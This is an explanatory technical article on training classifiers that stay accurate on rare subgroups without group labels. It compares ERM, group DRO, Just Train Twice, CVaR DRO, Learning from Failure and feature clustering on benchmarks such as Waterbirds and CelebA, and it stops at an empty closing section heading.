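# Group robustness without group labels: how reweighting methods find under-represented groups, and what misleads them

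## Why can an accurate classifier fail on a small group?

Group robustness is the ability of a classifier to do well on every part of its data, including the rare parts. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or online comments, into categories after training on examples that people have labelled. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. This average can be very high even when the model does badly on one kind of example, because that kind is rare. Researchers study why this happens and how to train models that avoid it. Since about 2020, much of their work has dealt with cases where nobody has recorded which training examples belong to the rare kind.

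The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The counts below come from the appendix of *Mind the GAP* (2024). The accuracies come from *Just Train Twice* (2021), in which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way and measured its accuracy on test images.

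| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

With each group weighted by its share of the 4,795 training images, the average accuracy is 97.3%. Yet the network gets more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land wrong. Put it behind a camera in a wood, where every bird has trees behind it, and that would be its error rate on all waterbirds. (The group names are easy to get wrong. The main text of *Mind the GAP* and the dataset table in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, both attach the largest count to waterbirds on water.)

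### The average loss and the shortcut

Each image has a label $y$, the kind of bird, and an attribute $a$, the background. A *group* is the set of examples that share both, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The background is a *spurious attribute* because it is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine the label. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the *minority groups*, which have far fewer images than the average group.

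For a model $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, the worst-group error is

$$\max_{g}\ \Pr\left[f_\theta(x) \neq y \mid g\right],$$

the error rate on whichever group has the highest one. *Worst-group accuracy* is one minus that, or 72.6% for the network in the table.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

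$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta).$$

Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction on example $i$, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $L_g$ is the average loss within that group. The right-hand side is the same sum arranged by group, which weights each group's average loss by its share of the training examples. Landbirds on land have a weight of 0.73, and waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.012. A small reduction in the average loss for landbirds on land therefore lowers the overall loss as much as a reduction 62 times larger for waterbirds on land.

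A rule that ignores the bird and predicts the label from the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, and all 240 of its errors fall in the minority groups. Judged by average loss, this is a good rule. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for regression, that relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on test data that resemble the training data. Relying on such a feature does harm when the proportions of the groups change.

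The background is also easy to learn. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports a test on coloured images of handwritten digits, in which colour matched the label 90% of the time. The two directions in which the raw images varied most mainly encoded colour, and networks learn such high-variance features early in training. Forest or sea fills much of a Waterbirds image, so the background is probably a high-variance feature that networks learn early there too.

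*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves the effect in a simple model. The inputs are strings of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on the product of the first two values, so neither predicts it alone. The third value agrees with the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases, which form the minority. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent (small repeated steps that reduce the loss) learns this shortcut first, exponentially fast, and the shortcut's growth then holds back learning of the true rule. As $d$ grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with about as many examples as it would need to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut.

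That theorem needs $\lambda$ to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows. For a fixed $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut. Waterbirds, with its fixed 5% of exceptions, looks more like this milder case. A network that used only the background would score 0% on both minority groups, while the one in the table gets nearly three quarters of those images right. It has learned to use the bird, but on some images the background still has more influence on its prediction.

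The size of the gap depends heavily on tuning. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% from ERM on Waterbirds, while Liu and colleagues got 72.6%. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% after trying 50 random combinations of settings and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out images. Evaluating any claim that a special method beats ERM therefore requires checking how much effort went into tuning the ERM model.

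### The other datasets

Three more datasets are common in this literature. CelebA consists of celebrity faces, and the task is to say whether the hair is blond. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. CivilComments consists of online comments, which the model must classify as toxic or not. The ERM accuracies in the table are from Liu and colleagues.

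| Dataset | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group | ERM average | ERM worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| MultiNLI | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 (toxic, no identity mentioned) | 92.6% | 57.4% |

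In CelebA, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, and ERM misclassifies more than half of the blond men. In MultiNLI, the attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Of the pairs with such a word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest.

The cause of the failures is less clear on CivilComments. Researchers usually score it on 16 overlapping groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each of eight identities; the smallest group in the table comes from a coarser split into four. Label imbalance probably explains much of the low accuracy, since only 11% of all comments are toxic and a model tends to miss a rare label whatever the comment mentions. Liu and colleagues' ERM model does worst on *toxic* comments that mention Christians, at 57.4%, and gets 96.3% of the harmless comments that mention them right. Liu and colleagues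 also note that balancing the two labels does about as well on this dataset as a method that uses full group labels. These results only partly fit the usual explanation, which is that comments mentioning an identity are toxic more often than other comments (16% against 8%), so a model marks harmless ones as toxic.

These benchmarks are old, but larger models have not solved the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that classify an image by how well it matches a written description, with no training on the task itself. Models with more parameters tended to do better on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition (a rank correlation of 0.68). The correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy was weaker on CelebA (0.48) and near zero on UrbanCars (0.05), a dataset of cars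 in which the background and a nearby object can both mislead the model. When only model size varied, the larger model did better on UrbanCars in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. Higher worst-group accuracy was more consistently associated with larger and better-curated training data than with larger models.

### When every training example has a group label

If we know the background of every training image, the crudest remedy is to discard images until all the groups are the same size. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, 224 in all, and throws away 95% of the data. It works surprisingly well. Idrissi and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% this way. A less drastic remedy is to keep all the images and draw from each group equally often during training, which amounts to weighting each example by $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the size of its group. The background then no longer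 predicts the label in the data used for training.

Both remedies fix the balance in advance. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, adjusts it during training. Sagawa and colleagues replace the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta).$$

No mixture of the groups can have a higher average loss than the worst single group. A model with a low worst-group loss will therefore have a low average loss even if the groups' proportions change. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. During training, it raises the weights of groups with high loss and rescales all the weights to sum to one. Each example then counts in the next update in proportion to its group's weight.

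Sagawa and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on three datasets, tuning for each method how strongly to penalise large parameters and when to stop training.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM. Some groups are harder to fit than others, and a weight based only on group size doesn't reflect this. Sagawa and colleagues also constructed a small example in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights ends at 1.0. The example relies on a non-convex loss, with several separate minima, and neural networks also have non-convex losses.

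Group DRO's advantage is smaller in practice than this suggests. Across all four datasets, Idrissi and colleagues measured an average worst-group accuracy of 80.5% for group DRO and 78.8% for discarding examples. That lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding examples does slightly better, at 82.2% against 81.3%. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) still counts simple balancing as a strong baseline. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) extends group DRO to allow for shifts within each group as well as between groups.

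### When the group labels are missing

All of this depends on group labels, which most datasets lack. Labeling is expensive. For CivilComments, someone has to check every comment for every identity it might mention. People may also want to keep attributes such as religion or ethnicity private, and the law may not allow anyone to record them. Sometimes demographic labels cover only a fraction of the training data, which *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) treats as a common practical case.

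An attribute that nobody has thought of is a harder problem, because more money for labelling won't solve it. Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds in Waterbirds themselves, so they knew which attribute to label. People who collect real data don't have a list of the attributes to label. *SPELUNKA* (2026) makes the same point about models that combine images and text, since nobody knows all of their biases beforehand.

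In this literature, "without group labels" nearly always means without them on the *training* set. Most of the methods still choose their settings using true group labels on a smaller held-out validation set (1,199 images for Waterbirds). Just Train Twice does this, as does much newer work such as *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also fits its final layer on the held-out set.

For the training set itself, the usual approach has two phases. The first uses a model to estimate which examples belong to the neglected groups, and the second trains another model with those examples weighted more heavily. Just Train Twice selects the training examples that the first model gets wrong.

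The accuracies on Waterbirds show why a model's errors might help identify images from the minority groups. Suppose the first model made mistakes on the training images at the same rates as on the test images, which would require stopping its training before it memorised them. It would get about 128 training images wrong. About 64 of those would come from the two minority groups, which make up only a twentieth of the data. The other 64 would be ordinary pictures of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and they would also get extra weight in the second model's training.

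## How does Just Train Twice find a group it has no labels for?

Liu and colleagues set out Just Train Twice, or JTT, in four steps:

1. Train an *identification model* by ERM for $T$ epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set).
2. Run this model on the training set and collect every example it misclassifies. These examples form the *error set*, $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
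4. Train the final model on the new set, again by ERM.

The number $\lambda$ is the *upweight factor*. Counting an example $\lambda$ times multiplies its loss by $\lambda$, so the final model minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta).$$

None of the four steps uses a group label. Liu and colleagues used the validation group labels only to choose $T$ and $\lambda$, keeping the values that gave the highest worst-group accuracy. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary ERM, so with a large enough validation set the tuned method should do at least as well as ERM.

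The table shows the chosen settings and the resulting worst-group test accuracies. Group DRO, which had group labels for every training example, gives a rough upper limit.

| Dataset | $T$ | $\lambda$ | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

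On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 85%, but the revised paper gives 75%, which matches these accuracies. JTT also lowers average accuracy, from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds. The sample commands in Liu and colleagues' released code use an upweight factor of 4 for MultiNLI, while the paper lists 6.

### Why the first model has to stop early

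A large network that trains for long enough makes no errors on its training set, which leaves the error set empty and makes JTT equivalent to ERM. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM network on Waterbirds for 300 epochs and got a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had memorized these exceptions without learning much from them that carried over to new images.

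Sagawa and colleagues also tried two ways of limiting how closely the network fits its training data. When they stopped after one epoch, the network correctly classified only 4 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land (7.1%), the group with the lowest accuracy. When they trained with a strong $\ell_2$ penalty (a term added to the loss that keeps the network's parameters small), it classified 20 of the 56 correctly (35.7%), although it got 97.6% of all training images right. Both methods prevent the network from fitting every image, and the images it fails to fit come disproportionately from the group that contributes least to the average loss.

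On Waterbirds, JTT's identification model uses the same strong penalty as Sagawa and colleagues' network, 10,000 times the usual one, and also stops training after 60 epochs. It misclassifies 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, compared with 36 for their network, which used the penalty alone.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a theoretical reason to expect such errors early in training. They assign the spurious feature a strength $\beta_s$ and the true feature a strength $\beta_c$, and write $p$ for the share of training examples in which the spurious attribute agrees with the label. If

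$$\beta_s(2p-1) > \beta_c,$$

then training begins with a period in which the expected loss is below $\log 2$ on every majority example and above $\log 2$ on every minority example. A model that gives each of two labels a probability of one half has a loss of exactly $\log 2$, so in this period the model leans towards the wrong label on the whole minority and on nothing else. On Waterbirds $p$ is 0.95, and the condition only requires the background to be about 1.11 times as strong as the bird.

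The proof covers only a simplified regime in which a network's output changes almost linearly with its parameters, and it doesn't establish how long the period lasts. But Fazla and Hashemi also checked the order of learning on a real network. Using the Waterbirds images of landbirds on land, they separated each bird from its background and recorded the network's response to each part during training. The response to the background settled much sooner than the response to the bird.

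### What the error set contains on Waterbirds

If practice matched the theorem, the error set would be the 240 minority images. Liu and colleagues checked the error set against the true group labels, which JTT never used. For the worst group, the one on which ERM has the lowest test accuracy, they report *recall* (the fraction of the group that ends up in the error set) and *precision* (the fraction of the error set that belongs to the group). The worst group here is waterbirds on land, with a recall of 87.5% and a precision of 19.1%.

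Recall of 87.5% means that the error set contains 49 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. If those 49 are 19.1% of the error set, the whole set contains about 257 images. Liu and colleagues also report each group's *enrichment*, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. It is 15.92 for waterbirds on land, 6.97 for landbirds on water, 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land.

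The group sizes and these ratios imply how many images JTT selected from each group, and therefore what the final model trained on. The error-set counts in the next table, and all the figures to their right, are derived and do not appear in the paper. The four counts add up to 258, but each may be off by an image or two because the published ratios are rounded.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Images after upweighting by 100 | Share before | Share after |
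|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 | 73.0% | 12.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 | 22.0% | 47.9% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 7,015 | 3.8% | 23.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 | 1.2% | 16.2% |

For waterbirds on land, for example, 49 images counted 100 times and 7 counted once make 4,907.

The identification model is mediocre at detecting minority images. It finds 118 of the 240 and misses well over half of the landbirds on water. More than half of the images it selects are waterbirds on water, which are not a minority group. After upweighting, landbirds on land go from nearly three quarters of the data to the smallest of the four groups. Rounding can't explain this, since the error set would need 15 landbirds on land instead of 4 for the order to change.

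Upweighting removes most of the benefit of relying on the background, although the new mixture is still far from balanced. In the original training set, 85% of the images with water behind the bird show a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of the images with land. After upweighting, the figures are 67% and 56%. Waterbirds are now the majority on both backgrounds, so the best rule based only on the background is to answer "waterbird" every time. That rule would be right 64% of the time, whereas predicting the bird from the background was right 95% of the time in the original set. The final model therefore has to use the bird to lower its loss much further.

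Upweighting also makes training longer. The new set has about 30,300 images, so one pass through it takes more than six times as long as a pass through the original.

### The error sets of the other datasets

On all four datasets, the worst group made up a much larger share of the error set than of the training data, but the error sets differ a lot in size and content. The last column of this table is calculated from the other figures.

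| Dataset | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Group's share of training set | Error set's share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | 5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation word | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 30% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 11% |

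The error set includes waterbirds on water even though their background points to the right label, so the background can't explain all the errors. Liu and colleagues suspect label imbalance. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a briefly trained model tends to predict "landbird". The same thing happens in CelebA, where 15% of the people are blond. Blond women have an enrichment of 5.42 and make up about 14% of the training set, so they must be roughly three quarters of the error set.

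So an error set consists mostly of examples with the rare label, and it helps find groups only if the identification model also separates the groups within that label. The model does this well on Waterbirds, selecting 88% of the waterbirds on land and 13% of the waterbirds on water. It does this less well on CelebA, selecting 95% of the blond men and about half of the blond women.

On CivilComments, enrichment barely differs between identities. For all eight, it lies between 8.48 and 8.58 among toxic comments and below 0.1 among non-toxic ones. An enrichment of about 8.5 is nearly the highest a group can have when the error set covers 11% of the data, and 11% is also the share of comments that are toxic. The identification model must have labelled almost every comment non-toxic, so the error set is roughly the set of toxic comments. Counting them six times raises their share from 11% to about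 43%. JTT was therefore balancing the labels, which explains why Liu and colleagues found that plain label balancing does about as well on this dataset. The large gain on CivilComments is thus poor evidence that JTT can find hidden groups.

The training settings may explain why the model learned so little. For both text datasets, the best results came from training the identification model with plain stochastic gradient descent and the final model with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and two epochs, plain stochastic gradient descent probably changes the weights of a large pre-trained language model only slightly.

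MultiNLI has the three labels in equal proportions, so label imbalance can't help JTT find the worst group. The error set is broad, covering about 30% of the training pairs. Neutral pairs with a negation word, on which ERM does worst, are only 2.2 times as common in it as in the full data. That is still the highest enrichment of any group, and contradictions with a negation word, on which ERM does best, have the lowest (0.19). JTT's gain over ERM is smallest on MultiNLI, at 4.7 points.

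### What happens when the error set changes

To find out which parts of the error set matter, Liu and colleagues edited it and retrained the final model. On Waterbirds, they first removed all waterbirds on water. These are false alarms on a narrow view of the task, and removing them roughly doubled the error set's precision, but worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

The derived counts suggest why. If the upweight factor stayed at 100, the edit cut waterbirds on water from 48% of the training mixture to 6%, and all waterbirds from 64% to 35%. It also created a new shortcut, because 87% of the birds in front of water would now be landbirds. The false alarms had been offsetting the extra landbirds on water and keeping the rarer class well represented. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues describe a nearly identical test that removed every example whose background matches its label.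 They caution that they had tuned the upweight factor for the full error set, so part of the drop in performance may come from a factor that no longer suited the smaller set.

In the second edit, they replaced every image in the error set, including the 49 waterbirds on land, with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86%. JTT apparently works on Waterbirds by changing how much each group counts, and which images represent the group makes little difference.

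Another experiment in the appendix seems to contradict this. Liu and colleagues replaced the error-set images whose background matches the bird with random images of the same kind, and worst-group accuracy dropped significantly. This is probably because the swap changes the group counts. Of the images with matching backgrounds, 77% are landbirds on land. A random draw of 140 would contain about 108 of them and 32 waterbirds on water, where the original error set had 4 and 136. Waterbirds would fall from 64% of the final training mixture to about 30%. Liu and colleagues mention a change in label balance as one possible cause. Doing the same swap with the mismatched images changes the counts much less, and it lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly.

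For comparison, Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight exactly those training images whose attribute goes against the correlation. This is equivalent to using an error set with perfect precision and recall for the minority. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%.

Using a single factor to upweight the images that go against the correlation can't correct for both the misleading attribute and the rare label. On Waterbirds, counting the 240 such images 19 times would make the two backgrounds equally common for each kind of bird, so the background would no longer predict the label, but waterbirds would still be only 23% of the data. A larger factor would make waterbirds even rarer among the images with water backgrounds, because it would add more landbirds there. On CelebA, the images that go against the correlation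 are of blond men and non-blond women, and the non-blond women far outnumber the blond men, so a single factor mostly adds non-blond women. Upweighting JTT's errors corrects for both the attribute and the label, but this is partly luck. It works because the first model gets rare labels and rare groups wrong for similar reasons, and nothing guarantees that the two corrections will come in useful proportions on a new dataset.

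### How long the first model should train

JTT depends on how long the identification model is trained. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied the number of training epochs, $T$, from 20 to 100. Worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower on either side. A model stopped too soon has not learned the task, so its errors include many ordinary images. A model trained for too long starts to classify the exceptions correctly, so they drop out of the error set.

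The right number of epochs for the first stage differs between datasets. CelebA needed 1 and Waterbirds needed 60. Much of the gap is due to CelebA having 34 times as many images. Counted in parameter updates, the first stage lasted about 1,300 steps on CelebA and 4,500 on Waterbirds. These figures are closer, but they still don't give a rule for deciding in advance how long to train the first stage on a new dataset.

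Later papers have treated this as the method's weak point. *Discovering Environments with XRM* calls the number of first-phase iterations a "brittle hyper-parameter" on Waterbirds. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, objects that methods of this kind have to find a temporary window in training, and that in practice people find it using group-labelled validation data. Without such labels, most of the gain may disappear. When *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) chose JTT's settings by overall validation accuracy, JTT beat ERM on only one of four datasets, a simple set of handwritten digits.

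### Why not always upweight the highest losses?

JTT makes its list once and never revises it. An older method, CVaR DRO, keeps updating. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, and DRO again for distributionally robust optimization. For a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, CVaR is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples that currently have the highest losses:

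$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^n q_i = 1.$$

The weights $q_i$ add up to one, and none may exceed $1/(\alpha n)$, so the maximum puts all the weight on the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses. Minimizing CVaR means training on those examples, finding which examples now have the highest losses, and repeating.

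This objective is appealing because, without using group labels, a low CVaR guarantees a low average loss on every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, including groups that nobody has thought of. The constraints allow the weight to be spread evenly over any such group, so the group's average loss can't be higher than the maximum over all allowed weightings, which is the CVaR.

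Liu and colleagues adapted their implementation of CVaR DRO from Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), whose *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* made CVaR practical for large datasets. Their algorithms estimate the objective from small batches, and they proved that for convex losses the number of gradient computations does not grow with the size of the training set. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, CVaR DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. It beat ERM on all four datasets, though by only 0.1 points on MultiNLI, and scored below JTT on all of them.

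The choice of $\alpha$ is part of the problem. The guarantee covers waterbirds on land only if $\alpha$ is at most 0.012, their share of the training set. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and 0.2 worked best. With that value, the method trains on the 959 images with the highest losses, and the guarantee covers no group smaller than that. On CelebA they also tried 0.00852, the share of blond men, and that value worked best. But the upweighted set was then only as large as the group itself and contained just 13% of the blond men, while JTT's much larger error set contained 95%.

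CVaR DRO's upweighted set also keeps changing. Liu and colleagues found that the share of waterbirds on land that it upweighted fluctuated during training and at times fell to 20%, while JTT upweighted nearly 90% of them throughout. On MultiNLI, the worst group's presence in the set shrank steadily. One would expect this from a method that trains hardest on the examples with the highest loss, because once their losses fall, other examples take their place.

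To test whether the updating itself is harmful, Liu and colleagues made JTT more like CVaR DRO. They trained the identification model for 50 epochs as usual, but then replaced the error set every $K$ epochs with the final model's current errors. They retuned all settings for each $K$.

| Epochs between updates ($K$) | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% |
| 20 | 72.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% |
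| 50 | 88.6% |
| Never (standard JTT) | 86.7% |

With one dataset and differences of this size, the safest reading of Liu and colleagues' results is that frequent updates to the error set hurt. This is weaker than their conclusion that holding the set fixed appears to be critical. Updating every 10 or 20 epochs did a lot of damage, but updating every 30 did none, and updating every 50 gave a better result than never updating. The trend isn't smooth either, since updating every 10 epochs did better than updating every 20. Liu and colleagues leave open why frequent updates hurt.

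There is also a more basic objection to CVaR as a way of finding groups. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, looked at what happens when the loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input and has an average error rate $e$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{e}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

If the loss simply counts errors, CVaR depends only on how many errors the model makes. Suppose one model gets all 240 minority images of Waterbirds wrong, and another makes 240 errors scattered evenly over the training set. With $\alpha = 0.2$, both have a CVaR of 25%. The model with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest CVaR, and ERM already minimizes average error. Actual training uses a smoother loss that also depends on how confident the model is, so CVaR DRO produces a different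 network from ERM. But the objective still gives examples that share an attribute no more weight than equally hard examples that are unrelated.

Some examples are hard to fit because they are outliers or have wrong labels. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR DRO did worse than ERM, and its test accuracy fluctuated during training. They then removed the 1,000 training examples that were hardest to fit, about a fifth of the data, in five rounds of 200. On the remaining data, CVaR DRO was stable and accurate. It had put much of its weight on outliers, which always have high losses and so always return to the upweighted set. JTT also selects examples by their errors and cannot distinguish an outlier from a member of a neglected group, so mislabelled examples are a problem for it too.

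JTT's lead over CVaR DRO has not held up in every comparison. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran 20 methods on 12 datasets and chose all settings by accuracy on the worst *class*, without using group labels. CVaR DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than JTT on Waterbirds (75.5% against 71.2%), CelebA (60.2% against 48.3%) and CivilComments (62.9% against 51.0%), but lower on MultiNLI (48.2% against 65.1%). Of these four datasets, JTT beat ERM only on Waterbirds, by two points.

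The missing group labels are one likely reason. Another is that the search by Yang and colleagues left out settings that JTT relies on to limit memorization in the first stage. They varied the length of that stage between 20% and 80% of the training steps, but not the strength of the $\ell_2$ penalty, and their lowest learning rate for image networks was ten times the one Liu and colleagues had chosen. A network trained that way can probably memorize many of the minority images before the first stage ends, which keeps those images out of the error set.

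## What other signals can reveal the groups, and how precise must the guess be?

JTT uses the errors of a briefly trained network as its signal. These errors disappear once the network has memorized the exceptions, and on Waterbirds they included more waterbirds on water than minority images. Researchers have therefore looked for other signals of group membership, some available earlier in training and some later.

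### The loss of a deliberately biased network

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning from Failure* that a spurious attribute did harm only when it was easier to learn than the label. They trained networks on images of coloured digits, 99% of which had a colour that matched the digit. On a test set where colour and digit were unrelated, a network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% when its training data had no such correlation. While this network trained on the correlated data, its loss on images with matching colours fell quickly towards zero, but its loss on the other images rose at first and fell only later.

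Learning from Failure (LfF) exploits this difference by training two networks side by side. The first should be as biased as possible, so it uses a generalized cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{GCE}(p_y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$. For larger $q$, the gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$, which favours examples that the network already gets right.

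Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the network's score for the correct label is nine times as large for an image with $p_y = 0.1$ as for one with $p_y = 0.9$. With $q = 0.5$, the extra factor reduces this ratio to three. Even an image with $p_y = 0.01$ then produces a gradient only about as large as the image with $p_y = 0.9$. Confidently misclassified exceptions therefore have little influence on this network, and it keeps relying on the shortcut.

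The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but each example has the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)},$$

where $f_B$ is the biased network and $f_D$ is the second one. If the two losses are equal, the weight is 0.5. An ordinary image with a loss of 0.05 under $f_B$ and 0.45 under $f_D$ gets a weight of 0.1, while an exception with losses of 3 and 1 gets 0.75. As $f_D$ learns the exception, its own loss falls and the weight rises towards 1. CVaR DRO does the opposite, dropping an example once its loss has fallen. This may be why LfF can recompute its weights at every step, although frequent updates hurt JTT.

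When 99.5% of the coloured digits followed the colour rule, LfF raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used true group labels, reached 59.7%. Across three datasets and four strengths of correlation, LfF beat group DRO in 11 of 12 comparisons. But in these tests Nam and colleagues added the spurious attribute themselves (a colour or a type of image corruption), and it was far easier to learn than the label. They also reported average accuracy over a test set with equal numbers of every combination of label and attribute, and an average can hide low accuracy on one group.

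### Clusters in the learned features

Members of a group share an attribute, so a network may represent them similarly even without labels for the attribute. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses this similarity to find groups. Its method, GEORGE, trains a network by ERM and compresses the activations of the second-to-last layer to a few dimensions. It then clusters the examples of each label separately and treats the clusters as groups in group DRO.

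Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which matter most here. Sohoni and colleagues therefore split the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and filtered out the spurious ones. They also used accuracy on the worst cluster to choose which version of the final network to keep, so this choice needed no validation group labels.

Their argument for why this should work is that a network's prediction depends only on its features. If two groups with the same label had identically distributed features, the network would have the same error rate on both. A standard inequality makes this exact. For groups with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and feature distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$,

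$$|e_1 - e_2| \le \text{TV}(P_1, P_2),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_1$ and $P_2$ give to any one event. A network with a large accuracy gap must therefore separate the two groups to some extent.

The guarantee is weak, though. Liu and colleagues' ERM network correctly classified 96.3% of waterbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land, so the distance is at least 0.237. Given equal numbers of both, some rule must sort at least 62% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Assigning every misclassified bird to the land group and the rest to the water group achieves 62%, but this is the same signal JTT uses. Clustering helps only if the features separate the groups better than the inequality requires.

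On four image tasks, GEORGE reduced the worst group's error rate by an average of 22%, while group DRO with true group labels reduced it by 51%. Clustering on features from a large pretrained network did substantially better, in some cases nearly matching true group labels, so the features ERM learned from the task were apparently part of what limited GEORGE.

### Splits that change what the attribute predicts

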